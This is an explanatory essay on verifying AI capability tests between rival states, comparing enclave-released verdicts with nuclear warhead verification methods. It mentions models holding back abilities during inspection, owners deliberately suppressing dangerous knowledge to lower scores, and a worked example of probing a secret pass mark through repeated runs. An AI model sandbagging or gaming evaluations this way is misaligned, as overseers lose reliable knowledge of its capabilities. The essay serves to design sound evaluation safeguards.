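Nobody seems to have published an account of a real AI evaluation that adds calibrated noise to its scores to protect the test items. Classified evaluations might do so without anyone outside knowing. Trask and colleagues don't mention noise, rounding or a limit on runs in their account of the 2026 pilot. AVERI did use fresh questions, the reserve prompts from AILuminate. The suppliers had written them under strict non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons didn't share them widely even within its own working groups.

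Contest organisers rely on cruder versions of these defences. When Blum and Hardt wrote in 2015, Kaggle mainly limited how often entrants could submit and, to some extent, how precisely it reported scores. Its scores had five decimal places, far too many to stop the attack Blum and Hardt described. They suggested trying the Ladder in a live contest.

Researchers have designed ways to release scores privately outside language-model testing. *Benchmarking Fraud Detectors on Private Graph Data* (2025) describes how to publish the scores of fraud-detection programs without exposing the people in the data. With ten programs, the method gives each score a tenth of the total $\varepsilon$, which the paper predicts will reduce accuracy. If the organisers publish only the winner's name, the privacy loss doesn't grow with the number of programs.

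An owner choosing between 20 versions of a model could use the second method. The enclave would add noise to each score and release only the name of the top-scoring version. On the 100-item test, noise of 2.8 points per score would give the whole comparison an $\varepsilon$ of 1. Publishing all 20 scores would need ten times as much noise for the same $\varepsilon$. The name would carry at most 4.3 bits, but it wouldn't show whether that version was dangerous.

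## What is the least a result can say and still be useful to rival states?

Releasing only the name of the best version suits an owner choosing between its own models, but a rival state needs to know whether a model is dangerous and have a way to settle the matter if the other side disputes the answer. Researchers in nuclear arms control have worked on a similar problem for more than 20 years. Their usual solution is a sealed device that shows either a green or a red light.

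### Seven formats

The table compares seven formats for the 100-item test, with the limit on leakage for one run.

| Release | Bits per run | What the evaluator can do with it | What a disputing party can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | 1.6 million | Regrade answers, look for deliberate underperformance, train a model on the text | Every mark |
| Item-by-item marks | 100 | Compare two versions question by question | Whether the marks add up, and which ones change in a repeat run |
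| Scores on five topics | 20.9 | See which dangers the model poses | Whether a repeat run gives similar scores on each topic |
| One whole-number score | 6.7 | Track progress and see how close the model is to a limit | Whether a repeat run gives a similar score |
| One of five bands | 2.3 | Sort models by level of concern | Whether a repeat run gives the same band |
| Pass/fail verdict | 1 | Apply a rule | Whether a repeat run gives the same verdict |
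| Signed statement that the test ran | 0, if every run finishes | Confirm that the owner tested the declared model | Whether the model, test and code match the agreed fingerprints |

Only transcripts let anyone check the grading, and the owner would also need the questions to argue that an answer deserved a better mark. With the shorter formats, the only remedy is another run, which can expose a chance result or a faulty machine but repeats any mistake in the questions or the grading code.

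A single overall figure can also hide important differences between the parts of a test. South and colleagues give the example of a facial-recognition system whose overall accuracy conceals that it works much better on white and male faces. On the test with five topics, a model that solves all 25 nerve-agent questions and nothing else scores 25, far below a limit of 60. The enclave can catch this and still release only one bit if it compares each topic score with a separate limit and reports the model as dangerous when any score reaches its limit.

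The signed statement contains no result. It would suit an agreement that requires states to test their models but leaves the response to them. The evaluator wouldn't learn whether the model was dangerous, but it would know that the rival government had received a result and couldn't later claim ignorance. The two sides would have to agree on how to compute the fingerprints. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, a 2025 paper, describes a prototype for tracking warheads that combines hash functions, including the Russian standard GOST, so that the two sides don't have to trust the same one.

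### Green light or red light

A state that dismantles a warhead under a treaty has to convince inspectors that the object in a closed container is what the state says it is, without revealing the design. An information barrier measures the object, processes the data inside a sealed unit and shows only whether the object passed.

Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier for nuclear inspections in 2007. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes two prototypes. A detector records gamma rays from the container, and an electronic unit compares their energies with those of the declared material. The unit shows a green light if the material is there and a red light if it is absent or there is too little of it, then deletes the data.

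The two countries tested the prototypes in an exercise in June 2009, with their real roles reversed. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear-armed state dismantling a bomb, and Britain played the inspectors. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, and both prototypes worked.

A later version of the device checks whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes is above an agreed threshold, because a state may regard the exact ratio in its warheads as secret, according to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). This is the same as releasing a verdict instead of a score. The team tested the device on plutonium samples in Scotland in 2012, improved its accuracy and tested it again in 2014. The 2015 paper still describes it as a research tool and identifies the challenge as interpreting the device's light when nobody outside the host country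 knows the true ratio.

A host that tampered with the device could make it show green for an empty container, and an inspector that tampered with it could make it record the warhead's design. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, say that reliable information barriers have so far proved difficult to build for this reason. The UK government requires both parties to approve any equipment as unable to acquire sensitive information and limited to the agreed tasks.

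Norway and Britain therefore used simple commercial components. The inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and could then take apart the one removed. The team also wrote the analysis software in both a high-level language and assembly code to find out which was easier to check.

The two sides can also disagree about the checking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* quotes an account in which the monitoring team didn't expect to have to justify its decisions about equipment. The host team expected an equal say, because a badly handled check could make its side appear to have broken the treaty. The same disagreement could arise over an enclave, which is much harder to inspect. An AI chip contains tens of billions of transistors, and taking one apart doesn't show in any simple way what it does.

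### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret in the first place, in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). They argued in another paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, that information barriers make inspection equipment more complex and harder to authenticate. Their method shines neutrons through two objects to see whether they are the same:

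1. The two sides agree on a number, $N_{\max}$, which is the count each detector should show if the beam reaches it with nothing in the way.
2. In private, the host measures how many neutrons pass through a genuine warhead to each detector position $i$. It calls this number $N_i$ and preloads the detector with a count of $N_{\max} - N_i$, like a photographic negative.
3. The host presents several sets of preloaded detectors. The inspector chooses at random which set to use with which object. One of the objects is a reference warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine.
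4. The beam passes through each object and adds to the counts. If the object matches the reference, every detector shows $(N_{\max} - N_i) + N_i = N_{\max}$.

The inspector sees the same number everywhere, apart from random variation. Since the inspector could have predicted this result before the measurement, the inspector learns nothing about the warhead from it.

The random choice makes it hard for the host to cheat. A host with a fake warhead could preload one set of detectors to match the fake, but it doesn't know which object the inspector will use that set on. With one fake and one genuine warhead, the inspector has an even chance of exposing the fake in each round, provided the detectors can tell the two apart. After five rounds, the host's chance of going undetected is 1 in 32. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five.

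Philippe and colleagues tested the idea on a stand-in warhead made of aluminium and steel cubes. Their detectors were tubes of gel in which neutrons produce bubbles, and $N_{\max}$ was about 1,200 bubbles. With a matching object, the counts varied no more than chance would explain. Swapping the pattern from left to right, or adding or removing a steel cube, produced differences that would occur by chance less than once in a trillion tries. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect, because a difference that large would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. The researchers suggested a stricter test or repeated measurements for such cases.

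If the objects don't match, the counts are no longer flat and reveal part of the secret. Philippe and colleagues see this as a possible deterrent to cheating. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review from the US Sandia National Laboratories, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out that honest mistakes would leak information too. A slightly misaligned object would leave visible edges, and if the beam never switched on, the detectors would show the entire preload. Errors too small to notice in one measurement could also add up over many, as small leaks do over repeated scores.

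The method also shows only that the objects are alike. Marleau and colleagues note that they could all be equivalent to empty containers unless the inspector has another reason to believe the reference is a real warhead.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The green light is a good analogy for an AI verdict, but the neutron protocol is not. The protocol reveals nothing because both sides know in advance what an honest result looks like, as with Lampson's purchase order. But an evaluator tests an AI model because it doesn't know what the result will be.

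The closest AI equivalent to the neutron protocol is checking that two models are identical, such as the one the owner submitted and the one it deployed. An enclave can easily do this by comparing their fingerprints. Judging how dangerous an unfamiliar model is would be more like working out what a new kind of bomb can do.

In the warhead protocol, only the host has a secret to protect, because both sides know the angle and energy of the beam. In an AI evaluation, the test is secret too. A model can also hold back its abilities during an inspection, which a warhead can't do. And because a model's owner can keep another copy, deleting the inspected one may not eliminate the model the way dismantling a warhead eliminates the warhead.

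AI evaluations also differ from neutron measurements in how often they can be repeated. A neutron measurement could take tens of minutes to hours, and Marleau and colleagues doubt that inspectors could do many more than tens per object. An enclave can run a test thousands of times, so the agreement has to limit the number of runs.

Choosing hardware at random at the last minute could be useful for enclaves. Marleau and colleagues consider last-minute random choice one of the most important parts of the warhead protocol and note that it doesn't depend on the type of detector. For example, the owner could deliver ten servers, and the evaluator could pick one for the test and take the other nine apart. If the owner had doctored one server, the test would have only a 10% chance of running on it. But the evaluator would have to recognise a doctored chip, and Baker and colleagues list checking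 a chip's scanned layout against its design as an unsolved research problem.

### Finding the pass mark

A verdict from a single run reveals little, but a model's owner can use several runs to find the score at which the verdict changes. Suppose a score of 60 or more out of 100 counts as dangerous, this threshold is secret, and the owner's model can solve every question. The owner makes versions of the model that answer only a share of the questions, chosen by a rule based on their wording. Each larger share includes all the questions in the smaller ones.

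| Run | Share of questions the model answers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Not dangerous |
| 2 | 75% | Dangerous |
| 3 | 62% | Dangerous |
| 4 | 56% | Not dangerous |
| 5 | 59% | Not dangerous |
| 6 | 61% | Dangerous |
| 7 | 60% | Dangerous |

The owner concludes that the pass mark is about 60 but can't be sure of the exact figure, because a rule that selects 60% of questions on average may select 55 or 65 of these particular questions. Repeating the search with two other rules would bring the total to about 20 runs and reduce the error to about 3 points.

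Even if an owner knows the pass mark, it can use verdicts to learn how hard the secret test is by submitting models whose strength it knows from public tests. With ten such models, it needs at most four runs to find the weakest one judged dangerous. This is probably more useful than the pass mark, because it shows the owner how capable a model it can deploy.

Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell (2018), in *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation*, address this problem for companies that buy AI systems. They propose keeping the test secret and adding noise to the pass/fail decision, so models near the threshold may get the wrong verdict. They prove that a buyer can use $n$ test items to judge roughly $n^2$ models before needing new items.

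The proof requires a much larger test than the rough formula suggests. To guarantee, with 95% probability, the right verdict on every model whose true score is at least 10 points from the threshold, the theorem requires about 6 million items. A real test would probably do much better than its guarantee, but the theorem gives no useful assurance for a test of 100 items.

Rival states may do better to make each trial risky for the model's owner. The agreement could allow owners to submit only models they intend to deploy, and ban deployment of any model that gets a "dangerous" verdict. An owner who ran the search in the table would get four such verdicts in seven runs, which would be hard to explain.

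### What a low result can mean

A "dangerous" verdict is fairly strong evidence, because a model can't easily solve hard problems by accident, although it may have seen the questions before. A "not dangerous" verdict could mean that the model lacks the ability, refused to answer, or held back on purpose. It could also mean that the harness, the software that gives the model its questions and tools, cut off its answers or broke down. The verdict alone doesn't show which of these is true.

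The enclave could check the equipment and release "invalid" as a third possible result. In the warhead experiment's protocol, the inspector picks some detectors after each measurement and exposes them to the beam again to confirm that they work. The enclave could similarly run a public model through the same harness and void the run if the model's score were far from its known score. This check wouldn't detect faults in the owner's model server, which the public model might not use.

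Deliberate underperformance is harder to catch. An owner who wanted a low score would suppress only the model's dangerous knowledge, so adding ordinary chemistry questions that any comparable model should answer wouldn't reveal the suppression. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could carry out the evaluation. It could read every transcript for signs of deliberate underperformance and release only its conclusion. They say this depends on favourable developments in AI. Each state would also have to be convinced that the other hadn't trained the system to be lenient.

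### What one bit reveals about a rival's model

A single verdict can be valuable intelligence. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival's best model can help make a nerve agent, and that the test gives the right verdict 90% of the time, whether or not the model can. A "dangerous" verdict raises that chance to 50%, and a "not dangerous" verdict lowers it to about 1%. The evaluator's government might speed up its own programme after the first verdict, or conclude from the second that the rival is behind. Verdicts on successive models would also show roughly when the rival gained the capability.

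An output budget can't prevent this, since answering the question takes at least one bit. The owner might even want the information to get out. Marleau and colleagues note that a host could deliberately fail a warhead inspection as a threat, or to keep others uncertain. They give the example of Saddam Hussein, who said he wanted his neighbours to believe he had nuclear weapons. A state could similarly submit its most dangerous model to advertise it.

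Two states that test each other's models could release one joint verdict on whether both models are below the limit. This takes one bit, instead of the two needed for separate verdicts. If the verdict is no, a state that knows its own model is below the limit can infer that the rival's isn't, but a state whose own model is over the limit learns nothing about the rival's. For the agreement to work, the enclave would also have to report privately to each state whether its own model was over the limit.

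### Releasing more only when needed

The two sides can agree to release only a verdict at first, and more only in defined circumstances. For the 100-item test with a limit of 60, the rules might look like this.

| Trigger | What the enclave releases |
|---|---|
| Every completed run | Signed statement and verdict |
| Score between 55 and 65 | Exact score |
| A repeat run gives the opposite verdict | Scores by topic and number of refusals |
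| One side still disputes the result | Ten randomly chosen questions and answers, for a joint panel to read in a closed room |

The trigger also reveals information, because if the enclave doesn't release an exact score, both sides know that the model isn't close to the limit. The first two rules allow 13 outcomes, consisting of two clear verdicts and the 11 exact scores from 55 to 65. A run therefore reveals at most 3.7 bits, compared with 6.7 if the enclave always released the score.

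The agreement needs to cap how often a dispute can lead to the panel reading ten of the model's answers, which could carry 160,000 bits at 1,000 tokens each. Otherwise an evaluator that wanted transcripts could dispute every result. Both sides should be reluctant to let a dispute get that far, because the evaluator would have to show the panel ten of its questions and the owner ten of its model's answers. Even so, one of those answers might be too dangerous for either side's panel members to read.

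The enclave doesn't need to store answers in case of a dispute, because it can repeat a run almost exactly if it has recorded the fingerprints and the random numbers. The British and Norwegian device also relies on repetition. It deletes its data immediately, so inspectors who doubt the light have to measure the object again. In a similar approach by South and colleagues, a model's provider answers immediately, keeps a small record, and produces a proof that takes much more computation only if someone challenges the answer.

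States should agree on the triggers before the first run and put them in the approved code. Britain and Norway saw why in a second exercise in 2010, when the host team was told to respond to requests but not to volunteer information. The inspectors left with an incomplete picture of the site and couldn't work out an inspection strategy. The two governments concluded that ad hoc arrangements are unlikely to work well, because a cautious host will impose heavy restrictions.

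### Who receives the result, and when

Rival states both need to receive the result. The procedure described by Trask and colleagues allows it to be sent only to the evaluator, and this would stop the owner from searching for the pass mark or counting topics. But the evaluator could then hide a favourable result, and limits on deployment work only if the owner knows the result.

The timing matters because the side that learns the result first can prepare its response or try to stop the other side from learning it. If the enclave sent the result first to the side that launched it, that side could switch the enclave off before the result was sent to the other side.

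To prevent this, the enclave could encrypt the result, send it to both sides and wait until both confirm that they have it. It would then send the key to both sides and to several neutral states, which would pass it on. If the host switched off the enclave before the key went out, neither side could read the result, and the agreement could void the run and call for a repeat. A host able to block all outgoing messages could still receive the key and keep it from the other side, so a neutral host would be safer. States that test each other's models could also release both verdicts together, so that neither has to reveal its result first.

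Other countries may want to see the result too. In a classic zero-knowledge proof, the verifier can't use the record to convince anyone else. Marleau and colleagues point out that arms control needs a record that can convince others, because other states want evidence that the two parties aren't colluding. An enclave's signed verdict can provide this evidence to anyone who trusts the chip maker. But the evaluator could also publish the verdict to embarrass its rival, and only the agreement could forbid that.

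### Proposals and talks between states

Published proposals for AI agreements focus more on how to check that a test is genuine than on what it should reveal. A verdict alone would be enough to enforce the kind of score limit that Baker and colleagues describe, though they treat whether such a limit would reduce the danger as a separate question. They also stress that states have to look for undeclared computing, through measures such as whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. A "not dangerous" verdict on a declared model gives rivals little reassurance if the state has a stronger model in a secret data centre.

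Scher and Thiergart name three main difficulties in evaluating another country's models: making sure the model being evaluated is the right one, keeping the process secure for both sides, and making the evaluation effective. The output format isn't on their list, although it affects the second and third.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) largely avoid the problem in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would limit the computation used to train a model, banning training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and requiring approval and monitoring for those above $10^{22}$. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what they are used for, which doesn't require a secret test of the finished model. But Scher and colleagues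 acknowledge that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and that verification could still leak sensitive information.

The United States and China announced an official AI dialogue in September 2026. They agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and neither quoted passage mentions testing models.

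On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he was speaking a week before Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, where they planned to take the dialogue further. Exchanging best practices could help the two countries agree on what a pass mark or a verdict should mean. Neither country would have to run the other's secret test on its own models, and his reported remarks don't mention doing so.
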